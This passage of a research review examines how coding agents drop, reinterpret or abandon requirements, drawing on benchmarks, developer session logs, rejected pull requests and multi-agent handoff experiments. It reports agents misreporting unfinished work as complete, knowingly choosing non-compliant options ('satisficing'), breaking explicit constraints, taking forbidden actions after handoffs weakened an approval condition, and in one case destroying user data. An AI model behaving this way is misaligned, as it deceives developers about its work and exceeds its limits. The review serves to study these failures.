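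A requirement checklist copied from the instruction would include the manual in the example, because the developer mentioned it, but not a caller that neither the developer nor the agent knew about. To find such a caller, the agent has to search the project for the old name before it declares the task complete.

### Edits the task did not need

Agents also make the opposite mistake and change too much. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model's patches had 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patches, which makes them look far too large at first sight.

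Tests account for most of the difference. Without test files, the median model changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. Goel and colleagues also undid each block of changed code separately, reran the task's tests, and called the block unneeded if they still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers did, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

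In a second set of longer tasks, which mostly add features, 58% of the extra edits were code, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. Of the blocks of unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified that Goel and colleagues could check further, 89% changed how the program behaved, for instance by raising an error for certain inputs.

A large patch is therefore no evidence that an agent has covered every place. The agent can write dozens of lines of new tests and still miss an old caller, because it has to find the caller to update it but doesn't have to find anything to write a new test. Goel and colleagues included only patches that passed, so their results can't show how often an agent does too much in one place and too little in another. They do show that agents are often willing to write tests and documentation, with 81.5% of the SWE-bench Verified patches editing a test file.

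### What passing tests can hide

A test can reveal a missed edit only if it runs the code that needed the edit and checks something the edit would have changed. The maintenance script in the data-import example has no such test, so the agent can truthfully report that all tests pass.

Goel and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by applying their method to the developers' own patches. For 33% of the developers' code blocks, undoing the block made none of the task's tests fail. When they also compared the program's behavior on additional inputs, this fell to 3%. So most of those blocks affected the program's behavior in ways the tests didn't cover. An agent that left out one of these blocks but made all the developers' other changes would still have passed.

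The original tests in the proposals benchmark had similar gaps. Peng and colleagues created 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions, some of which left out a whole part of the proposal, and the original tests caught 61% of them. Adding 754 tests raised this to 96%. The wrong solutions were artificial, and Peng and colleagues kept only those that broke no existing behavior, so the 39% that the original tests missed isn't an estimate of how often real agents' incomplete changes pass. But scores based on a project's existing tests may well be too high.

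Removing code that the tests don't seem to need can also leave a change incomplete. Goel and colleagues tried this with tests an agent would have had, both its own and the project's existing ones. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Most of the code removed by mistake did something that none of those tests checked.

An agent's own tests may be even less useful for finding unchanged places, because an agent that has overlooked a caller has no reason to write a test for it. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the code that agents had changed, and the agents' new tests caught 68% of them, but every planted bug was in a place the agent already knew about. In *OmniCode*, agents had to write tests that accept the correct patch and reject a set of failed attempts at the same bug. The best score for any model in any programming language was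 25%.

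## Traces that show whether a requirement was forgotten or given up

An outdated manual looks the same whether the agent forgot about it or decided it didn't need updating. A reminder may be enough if the agent forgot, but an agent that chose to skip the manual may skip it again for the same reason, even when reminded.

One way to tell whether an agent forgot a requirement or gave it up is to read the execution trace, the full record of the model's intermediate reasoning, tool calls and tool results during a run. If the agent wrote "the manual can wait" before it stopped, it hadn't forgotten the manual. But a trace that never mentions the manual doesn't prove that the agent forgot it, because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its output.

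Researchers can also ask the agent what the instruction required. A correct answer shows that the agent can state the requirement when asked, but not that the requirement influenced its work before the question.

### Admitting the miss and answering anyway

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gave an early sign that models don't always forget the requirements they miss. It uses the term "intent hallucination" for answers that omit or misinterpret part of a request, even if every fact in them is correct. One request asked for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o listed Magellan first, with the note "Although originally from Portugal". Another request asked for two old festivals celebrated only in England, and GPT-4o named Midsummer while noting that it is widely celebrated in Scandinavia.

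Hao and colleagues conclude that models often appear to know when they are omitting something, especially when the wrong answer is a famous one, but they don't report how often this happens. The models date from 2024, and none of them reasoned before answering. They write from left to right, so a model may have written "Magellan" first and the fact about Portugal only afterwards, when it could no longer change the name. The admission therefore doesn't show that the model considered the requirement before it chose the name.

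### Considering the right option and choosing another

Agents that reason before they act leave better evidence, because the reasoning comes before the code. Wang and Zhang use it to define specification satisficing, a term they base on the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. An agent satisfices on a requirement when three conditions hold:

1. It considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
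2. It commits to a different choice that does not meet the requirement as stated.
3. It accepts that second choice, because the choice does meet the requirement if one adds the agent's own assumptions.

The first condition separates giving up from forgetting, since an agent that has forgotten a requirement doesn't consider and reject a way to meet it. The third separates satisficing from knowingly breaking a rule, since a satisficing agent has, by its own assumptions, done what the task required.

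In their main example, the method that repairs failed data fields "while preserving structured fields", the trace shows why the agent read "preserving" so loosely. Suppose field `a` of a record converted correctly, while `b` and `c` failed. The user then supplies new data for `b` and a different value for `a`. The agent first considered changing only the failed fields, which would have left `a` alone but lost the original error message for `c`, which had no new data. To keep that message, which the task didn't ask for, the agent chose to merge all the new data into the original input, and this overwrites `a`.

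The agent could have preserved both `a` and the error message. In a later run with the remedy described below, it did so by keeping the original input and applying new data only to the failed fields, and the program passed all 69 tests.

### How often agents report such choices

Wang and Zhang looked for satisficing in DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Just before the agent wrote any code, they asked it where it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one such case in 61 tasks (54%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105 (93%). The table sorts the reported cases by the agent's reason.

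| Reason | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 227 |

Conflict between requirements was the least common reason for both models. Most of the reported reasons concern a single requirement and could come up in a list of any length. If conflict were the main reason, longer lists would be much riskier, because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of requirements.

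These figures don't measure how often agents dropped requirements, because the agents had not written the code yet and the count includes cases where they were still undecided. Two other AI agents classified the reports, and a researcher checked only the cases where the two disagreed. The question could also have led agents to look for something to report. In ordinary runs without the question, Luna succeeded on 47.1% of the tasks for which it reported satisficing when asked and on 40.9% of the rest, so its reports of satisficing did not predict failure.

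The agent's stated reasons call for even more caution than the counts. In its original reasoning about the data fields, the agent gave keeping an error message as its reason. When asked later, it called the requirement ambiguous and described its choice as the "simplest implementation" and "a judgment call". All of these may have played a part, or the agent may have produced a plausible justification each time. The trace is good evidence that the agent was aware of the requirement, because the compliant option appears in it before the code, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent rejected that option.

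### Asking about a choice can change it

Wang and Zhang turned their question into a remedy called SATISFIX, which works in two steps:

1. A message that claims to come from the people who wrote the task says they may revise the description. It asks the agent to advise them by listing each requirement it plans to handle differently, its choice and its reason. The agent doesn't have to call any of these choices a mistake.
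2. The next message admits that the first did not come from those people and says the task is unchanged. It asks the agent to list the alternatives to each choice and plan how to check them against the task. The agent then carries out the plan, settles each choice and writes the code.

Over four runs, SATISFIX raised the share of DeepSWE tasks completed from 44.3% to 50.2% for Luna, from 53.3% to 57.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42.3% to 47.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. Luna's gain equals about one in nine of the tasks it failed without SATISFIX. Five models also improved by an average of 7.1 points on a hard subset of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but that subset has only 51 tasks, and three of the five models gained just two or three tasks.

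The gain on DeepSWE came mostly from the 61 tasks where Luna had reported satisficing. Its success rate on those tasks was 8.6 points higher with SATISFIX than without, compared with 1.4 points higher on the others. This supports the idea that some of the reported choices would have caused failures. Reopening many choices at once may not help, though. DeepSeek did better with SATISFIX when it had reported one or two cases of satisficing, but worse when it had reported three or more (44.4% with SATISFIX, 54.2% without).

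To find out which part of the remedy mattered, Wang and Zhang tested variants of it with Luna. Luna completed 56 of the 113 tasks with the full remedy and 49 without it. With a variant that repeated the task description and asked the agent to check its plan for mistakes, it completed 50. If Luna had forgotten requirements by that point, rereading them should have helped more. But the agent hadn't started coding yet, so the result is weak evidence of what it might forget during hours of work.

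Another variant included the request for the report but not the request to reconsider. It completed 54 tasks, five more than the unmodified agent. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of a few tasks could be chance. Still, the result suggests that describing a choice can be enough to make an agent change it. Questioning an agent in the middle of a task may therefore lead it to fix the omission that the question was meant to detect.

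### Questioning a copy of the agent

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by putting the questions to a separate copy of the agent. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance platform Upwork. The agent gets an incomplete request and questions a simulated client until it is ready to start. Two separate runs then begin from the saved conversation. In one, the agent builds the program, and in the other, it answers questions about what the client wants. The questions can't influence the program because the run that builds it never receives them.

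The tasks contain 512 requirements, each with its own question and tests. The table shows how often each model's program failed a requirement's tests, and how often it did so even though the model had explained the requirement correctly. The totals and the last column are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Requirements failed | Explained correctly but failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
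| GPT-6 Astra | 11.1% | 7.6% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.1% | 6.8% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.4% | 6.8% | 51% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 14.2% | 6.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 6.4% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.7% | 6.4% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.2% | 7.6% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.2% | 6.1% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 23.2% | 7.8% | 34% |

About two thirds of the strongest model's failures were on requirements it could explain. The share of requirements that models explained but still failed was about the same for stronger and weaker models, so the stronger ones did better mostly because they understood more of what the client wanted.

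These cases also include what looks like a coding mistake rather than a dropped requirement. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should raise an error for malformed historical data but accept an empty history. However, its code first converted the input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history, so no error appeared.

The copy answers questions from the conversation as it stood before any coding began. A correct answer makes it unlikely that the agent never learned of the requirement or misunderstood it, but the agent that built the program could still have forgotten it, given it up or made a mistake in the code. To narrow down the cause, Li and colleagues would also have to read the trace of each failed run.

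A model may know a requirement even if it answers a question about it poorly. When asked about a search filter, Luna didn't say what should happen when no items match, but its program handled that case correctly. Depending on the model, 34% to 68% of the requirements whose answers were graded wrong still passed their tests.

Many of the other failures occurred because the agent never asked for a requirement and so never received it, which means the requirement wasn't dropped. In typical conversations, agents obtained full information on only about a third to a half of the requirements missing from the initial request. Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash failed about 7% and 9% of requirements when they received the complete set at the start, compared with 17% and 22% when they had to ask.

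Li and colleagues also let the same two models ask questions while coding. Luna completed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash 13% instead of 39%. Both also explained the requirements less well. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have mixed up old assumptions with newer answers, but the agents may also have learned less from the client.

### A requirement that disappears within one response

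In *Take It from Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had agents write down the requirements, which can show where one disappears. The agent takes over a project partway through and reads the earlier messages and a new request. In a single response, it then lists the relevant requirements as they stood before the request and as they stand after it.

In one project, a client asked to move the battery connector on a circuit board to the back, opposite the USB-C port. Claude Opus 5.5's first list recorded the board's existing layout, including eight mounting holes of a given size. Its second list contained only the connector. The client hadn't withdrawn the layout requirements, and the model had written them down moments earlier, so neither a long gap nor a shortened history can explain the omission.

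This looks like forgetting, but the prompt asked for the updated state of every "affected" requirement, and a model could reasonably decide that moving a connector doesn't affect the mounting holes. The agent's delivered board also passed the check on older requirements. It failed because the connector was in the wrong place, and the connector's position was the one requirement the model had kept in its second list. Wang, Fu and colleagues don't claim that the omission caused the failure.

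The wider results can't show how common such omissions are, because an updated list counted as wrong if it missed a requirement, added an extra one or got a single detail wrong. By that standard, none of the six combinations of model and scaffold produced a correct list for any of the 312 requests that were clear enough to act on.

In a separate, clearer run on the same circuit board, GPT-5.6 Sol received a correct list of the updated requirements, so it didn't have to work them out. It changed the design summary and a structured description of the board to put the connector on the back, but the board file it delivered was byte-for-byte identical to the original. The agent can't have overlooked the request, because it wrote the new position into two other files. It may have forgotten the last step, failed to edit the board file or treated the description as sufficient, but the files alone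 don't show which.

Across all runs with a correct list, 184 of the 219 submitted projects still worked and preserved the older requirements but failed the test for the new request. An untouched project would have done the same, since every project had these results before the agent began.

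## Logs of coding agents at work with developers

In real work, developers rarely have a written list of requirements with a test for each one. The first sign that an agent missed something is often the developer's next message, such as "you forgot the manual". *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used messages like this to find failures in 20,574 sessions of real work on 1,639 software projects. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor with a built-in agent, and the rest at the command line.

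### Failures that developers complained about

Tang and colleagues processed the sessions in three steps, all with GPT-5.4:

1. The model read each session as a whole and recorded episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. It had to quote the messages that showed this. The result was 29,896 records.
2. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotes supported each record. It kept 16,118.
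3. In a third pass, it labelled what went wrong in each remaining episode, why, what it cost and whether anyone fixed it.

Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model's labels are less reliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, they matched the experts' judgment of what went wrong in 84% of cases and of the cause in 72%.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In an editor | At the command line |
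|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| It ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

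An episode can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The percentages are shares of episodes, and a session in which the developer never objected contributes no episodes. The table therefore doesn't mean that agents broke 38% of constraints or misreported 23% of tasks.

The two relevant categories, broken constraints and misreports, only loosely match dropped requirements. Many broken constraints are things an agent did despite an instruction, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop asking. Many misreports involve failed attempts, such as a feature the agent built and called finished even though it didn't work.

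Episodes that fall into both categories more closely match dropped requirements declared complete. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint. Tang and colleagues describe these as cases where the agent reported a condition as satisfied although something was visibly missing or a constraint was unmet. There were about 1,000 such episodes, which is 6% of all episodes and roughly one for every 20 sessions. A session can contain many tasks and more than one episode, so this is not a rate per task.

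In one misreporting episode, a developer asked an agent to go through "task 211" again, item by item, and confirm that everything was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. In the next message, the developer pasted an error showing that the database had no column for the extra IP addresses that the new feature was supposed to store. The agent may never have written the change that adds the column, or may have written it but not applied it. The conversation doesn't show which, and the cause label is "cannot determine".

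### Causes and trends

The model labeled 48% of all misreports "cannot determine". It labeled 74% of the broken constraints "instruction-following failure", which was reserved for cases with no more specific explanation and mostly repeats that the agent didn't follow the instruction.

Only 4.3% of all episodes were labeled "context loss", meaning the agent's output contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. This is weak evidence against forgetting as a common cause, because the model assigned causes from a short description and a few quotes, which may not show whether the agent forgot an instruction or abandoned it.

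Tang and colleagues also found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and misreports made up a growing share of episodes. These problems could still have become less frequent per message. For example, if episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages and the share of misreports rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 4 to 2.5 per 100 messages.

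The rise in misreports may be due to a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common in the later months and have a larger share of misreports among their episodes. The rise was not statistically significant in editor or command-line sessions taken separately, but the rise in broken constraints was significant in both. The shift may also explain part of the fall in the total, since command-line sessions had about 5 episodes per 100 user messages and editor sessions had about 13.

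Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and answers that sound finished more than honest reports, which are harder to measure. This explanation is plausible but can't be tested with the logs.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer and lost trust, but in 11 episodes the agent did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, its repeated changes to a cloud login system destroyed user data. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible fix, the agent corrected itself in 3% and acted after the developer objected in 91%. The 91% is high partly because an omission that the agent finds before the developer complains usually isn't counted as an episode.

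### Successful sessions with many corrections

Agents look much better in a second collection of logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered sessions from developers who used a logging tool called Entire and published the logs with their code. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions, and a revision in September had almost 18,000. The two collections overlap, because Tang and colleagues included 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in theirs.

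A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the success of each session from 0 to 100. It scored 90% of sessions at 50 or more in the first release and 87.5% in the revision. Yet in the revised data, users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts.

A session can score well despite repeated pushback from the developer, because the score applies to the whole session and pushback to single messages. Sessions in the first release averaged more than ten prompts. An agent could leave something out four times, add it each time the developer complained, and still end with a good result. Under the rating instructions, the model must consider how hard the user had to work but give heavy weight to how the session ended.

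A session can also score 50 when the agent left part of the work undone. Under the instructions, a session scores between 50 and 69 if the agent made meaningful progress but left "at least one significant sub-task" incomplete, or if the solution has a known defect. Only scores of 90 and above require every request to be fully resolved. The session in the earlier data-import example, where the agent met five of eight requirements and declared them all done, could well count as successful.

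Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, because Baumann and colleagues also count a message as a correction if the developer supplies missing context or changes the requirements partway, as in "actually, let's do X instead". The small model that labelled the messages agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

Reported failure rates depend heavily on what is counted. Baumann and colleagues found pushback after about 46% of prompts to Claude Code, not counting interruptions. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages at the command line, even though most of their command-line sessions come from SWE-chat. They used a stricter definition, counting only breakdowns that had held the developer up and that they could support with a quotation. The research lab Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, used a still stricter definition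 and found severe cases of overselling success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. None of these figures is a definitive failure rate, so each should be quoted with an explanation of what it counts.

SWE-chat probably also overstates success. If a developer gives up on the agent's work and commits none of it, the log never reaches the public project, so some of the worst sessions are missing.

### Pull requests that maintainers reject

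A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review before deciding whether to merge it. Maintainers sometimes explain why they reject one, so rejected pull requests are another place to look for unfinished work.

For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests by five coding agents and assigned a main reason for rejection to each of the 562 that were still accessible. Of these, 15, or just under 3%, were incomplete implementations. Another 19 were incorrect, 99 failed automated checks, and 142 duplicated other work. In 9 cases, the agent did not follow a reviewer's explicit instructions or misunderstood them. The largest group, 228, were closed without meaningful human review. Leaving those out raises the share of incomplete implementations to 4.5%.

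*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reports a much larger figure, classifying 50 of 326 unmerged bug fixes (15.3%) as "incorrect or incomplete fixes". But this category combines work the agent left out with work it got wrong. In Ehsani's sample, those two categories add up to 6%. Some of the remaining difference may arise because Alam and colleagues looked only at bug fixes, where a change that covers half of the problem is easily both incorrect and incomplete.

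An agent may also leave work unfinished because it broke down. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) separates fixes that leave key functionality incomplete from 23 pull requests where the agent or its provider failed. In one of those, Copilot reported that it had reached a request limit.

Most rejections reveal little about the agent's work. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback from reviewers on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed only 126 of 353 rejections (35.7%) to an observable failure by the agent.

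Pull requests that maintainers accept can have gaps too. A reviewer may have had the missing part added before merging, or may not have noticed the gap. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues and found that 38% of its solutions passed the maintainers' tests (METR, 2025). When METR reviewed some of the agent's pull requests by hand, none was ready to merge as it stood. The model is now old, but passing tests still doesn't guarantee that a pull request is ready to merge.

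Ehsani and colleagues also found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones, but the differences were small (0.17 and 0.10 on a scale where 0 is no difference and 1 is complete separation). Larger changes give an agent more chances to miss something, but they are also harder to review, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether bigger jobs lead to more omissions.

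SWE-chat also measures rework, using the share of agent-written code that ends up in the developer's commits. This share rose from 44.3% in the first release to 59.4% in the revision. It falls when someone discards or rewrites the agent's code, but not when the agent leaves out a requested update to the manual.

### Omissions that nobody reports

A developer can only complain about an omission after noticing it. In the data-import example, the developer would notice at once that the list of changed files was missing, but might not discover the outdated manual or the unfixed script for weeks. By then the session is over, and any complaint may go to a colleague. Developers who notice a small gap may also fill it themselves. Tang and colleagues exclude these repairs because they leave no trace in the conversation.

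Their second pass also removed many possible drops. Of the 13,778 records it discarded, about 4,900 (35.68%) described missing work that the agent might have done outside the visible chat, which is more than all the misreports that remained. When Tang and colleagues loosened the filter and reviewed 30 of the records it then let through, 27 were false positives, so restoring the discarded records wouldn't solve the problem. Someone would have to compare the conversation with the project's files to find out what the agent had done.

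Dropped requirements may go unnoticed most often when the work is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one researcher describes problems that include models overselling their work. The researcher often gives agents very large, difficult tasks with hard-to-check results and lets them run unattended for long periods, and expects this kind of use to make the problems both more common and more visible than usual. One person's experience can't show how common the problems are, but a less attentive user with the same tasks would presumably have complained less, so the log would have shown fewer problems.

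Unlike most benchmarks, the logs show developers changing their requirements as they see results and asking for things that few tests cover, such as marking a task as done only after they have approved it. In the logs, the developer is nearly always the one who has to find an omission and ask again.

The logs can't provide a drop rate, because nobody counted the requirements that developers issued. The roughly 1,000 episodes in which an agent broke a constraint and misreported its work could have come from 10,000 requirements, a rate of one in ten, or from a million, a rate of one in a thousand. For the same reason, the logs can't show whether longer lists lead to more drops or whether agents drop the last item more often than the first.

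Comparing models is also difficult. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*, a page that presents SWE-chat data as a test of whether developers accept an agent's work, notes that only one system answered each prompt. A model may draw fewer complaints because its tasks were easier or its users were more patient.

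## Requirements lost between orchestrator and subagents

The logs contain messages between a developer and an agent, but some agents also write messages to other agents, which the developer may never read. Usually, only the orchestrator reads the user's request. It writes a brief for each subagent and combines their reports into the final result. If a brief omits a requirement, the subagent can't look back at the request to find it, as an agent working from its own todo list could.

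### Four places to lose a requirement

Suppose the developer of the data-import program gives the same eight-item list to an orchestrator, which assigns the program's code to one subagent and the tests and documentation to another. A requirement can disappear at four points:

1. *Extraction.* The orchestrator works out what the request requires. It may miss item 7, the ban on changing public interfaces, or treat it as a preference.
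2. *Summarizing.* The orchestrator writes the briefs. "Update its callers in the three files that use it" may shrink to "update the callers", and the subagent then has no way of knowing that there are three files.
3. *Assignment.* Each piece of work needs an owner. The maintenance script contains a caller, but it is neither part of the import code nor documentation, so both briefs may leave it out.
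4. *Merging.* The orchestrator combines the reports. If a subagent reports that it did not update the manual and the orchestrator leaves this out of its final message, an honest report turns into a false completion declaration.

Item 8, the closing list of changed files, covers files changed by both subagents. Neither has a record of what the other changed, so each has to report its own files and the orchestrator has to combine the two lists. If the briefs don't ask for file names, both subagents can complete their briefs and item 8 can still be missing.

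Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced MAST, an older classification of failures in multi-agent systems. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) summarizes MAST's failure modes as problems with specification, coordination between agents, and verification. A dropped requirement could be a specification failure if the brief omitted it, a coordination failure if a report didn't mention it, or a verification failure if no agent compared the result with the request.

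### Requirements that turn into advice

A requirement can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this deactivation. In its example, company policy forbids sending a document to a vendor before a security review, and the approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

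They tested this with simulated office tasks in three stages:

1. A model with the full record identifies the unmet condition and the action it forbids.
2. A model writes a handoff. Depending on the test, the handoff carries the condition forward directly, compresses it, fits it into an existing plan, or leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out.
3. A model that has the handoff but not the full policy chooses an action.

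The first model identified the condition correctly in every episode, so any later loss must have occurred in the handoff.

| Handoff | Episodes | Condition deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 72 | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, with its structure kept | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
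| Compressed repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The 97.2% includes conditions that survive as advice, but Sun and colleagues also count a condition as deactivated if the handoff omits it or leaves out details the next agent needs to act on it. After repeated compression, 73.6% of the handoffs had lost or weakened the description of what was missing, so many of these cases may be closer to omission.

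These figures don't estimate how often ordinary delegation fails. The direct handoffs contained the condition by design, so their perfect score is only a baseline. For the repeated compression, a model simulated a series of handoffs within a single response. The last model was told to stop for an explicit condition but not for a caveat, so some of its forbidden actions followed from those instructions. Across all handoff types in the main experiment, deactivation varied by model from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action.

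A follow-up test supports the distinction between mentioning a condition and enforcing it. With damaged handoffs, the last model took a forbidden action in 81.2% of 64 episodes. Stating what was missing reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. A brief that forbids changing the public interface may therefore be more useful than one that just mentions it.

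In another test, the handoffs stayed the same, but the last model was told to check for authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. A test of the final result alone would have missed the damage, and another agent that received the same handoff without that instruction could still take the forbidden action.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) found that models' summaries preserve facts better than limits on their use. Models summarized conversations that contained private information and limits on its use, such as "for the scheduler only". A judge model scored each limit 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if omitted. The average score was about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while facts such as times and names survived almost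 completely in both.

A summary that accurately paraphrased every limit would score 0.75, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that a fifth of the limits disappeared. But the short summaries averaged 0.57, so they must have weakened or omitted some limits. Agents later revealed the private information in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, when the limit was vague, such as "use discretion", but in under 15% when it was explicit. A single agent that had seen the full restriction also leaked information, so handoffs can't be the only cause of leaks.

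### Summaries of summaries

Each handoff in a chain is another chance for an agent to leave something out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of shortening a text once from that of shortening it repeatedly. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds with its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain did only about as well as the single agent did after four.

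A chain of agents that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. The notes' short length explained only part of it. In the games where the loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of it when each note's writer could read the record of all earlier rounds. Instructions to revise the inherited note or keep a structured record of confirmed rules made little difference.

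Requirements that a user states outright should be easier to copy than these rules, which the agents had to work out themselves. But an orchestrator writing a second round of briefs would probably still do better to work from the original request than from its own earlier summary. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites related work by Xu and colleagues, who found that tying each call back to the original request reduced unauthorized actions.

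### A field name that never reached the subagent

These experiments were designed to produce lost requirements, but Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) looked for one in a more natural setting. In their benchmark, *AppSci-Bench*, an AI agent interviews a simulated business user and then builds another agent, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. The orchestrator conducts the interview and passes the programming to a subagent, which receives only the orchestrator's written instructions and the workspace files.

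Most missing context is hard to measure, but it is easy to check whether a field name is missing from the text. According to the orchestrator's instructions, the contents of any attached file would arrive in a field called `file_data`. In one build with Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator told the subagent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote a program that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished agent never saw the contract it was supposed to review.

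Srivastava and colleagues audited 292 builds by seven models and found a handoff loss in 29 of them (9.9%). All 29 had lost `file_data`. Among the 126 builds for tasks with attachments, the rate was 23.0%. These rates are lower bounds because the audit checked only the names of input and output fields, and it did not count a name as lost if the orchestrator passed it on after the subagent had written the code.

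Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in the contract-review task, which had 42 builds. A task about recorded customer calls also had 42 builds but only one loss. The specification for the calls task had a section repeating that the agent must decode `file_data`, while the contract-review specification did not. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an orchestrator is more likely to pass on a detail that appears with the task than one that appears only in its general instructions.

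Stronger models lost the name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each passed it on in all 18 builds with attachments. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8. When the two Opus models and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' coding scaffolds, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code, none of their builds failed to read attachments.

Contract-review builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The missing name doesn't explain the whole gap, because weaker models lost it more often and would probably have scored lower anyway. In 25 builds, the finished agent returned its answers in the wrong fields for other reasons. In 19, the orchestrator had never asked the business user which fields to use. In the other 6, the subagent had the names but made a mistake.

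### Facts and failures lost on the way back

A subagent may learn something that determines what the orchestrator should do. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this with simulated checks on bank customers. In one case, a customer has the same name as a politician on a watch list but a different date of birth and nationality. The bank's rules then forbid the agent to escalate the case. If a subagent finds these differences but doesn't report them, the orchestrator may escalate anyway.

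The study compared a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and an orchestrator with subagents. The table covers cases where a fact had to cross two boundaries between agents, and shows how many of the relevant facts discovered by the agents were missing from the handoffs.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
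| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The contrast between 0% and 85% needs qualification. A single agent has no handoff in which to lose a fact, and its 0% doesn't mean it always acted on the fact. The test measures the loss of facts found during the work, not of requirements from the user, although losing such a fact can cause the agent to break a rule. It also searches the handoffs for particular strings, so it may count some paraphrases as losses. The loss was only 6% with gpt-4.1-mini, and Li and Wang tested no frontier models. Only 8 of 596 runs finished the task with the correct escalation and no critical violation, so there were serious problems besides the handoffs.

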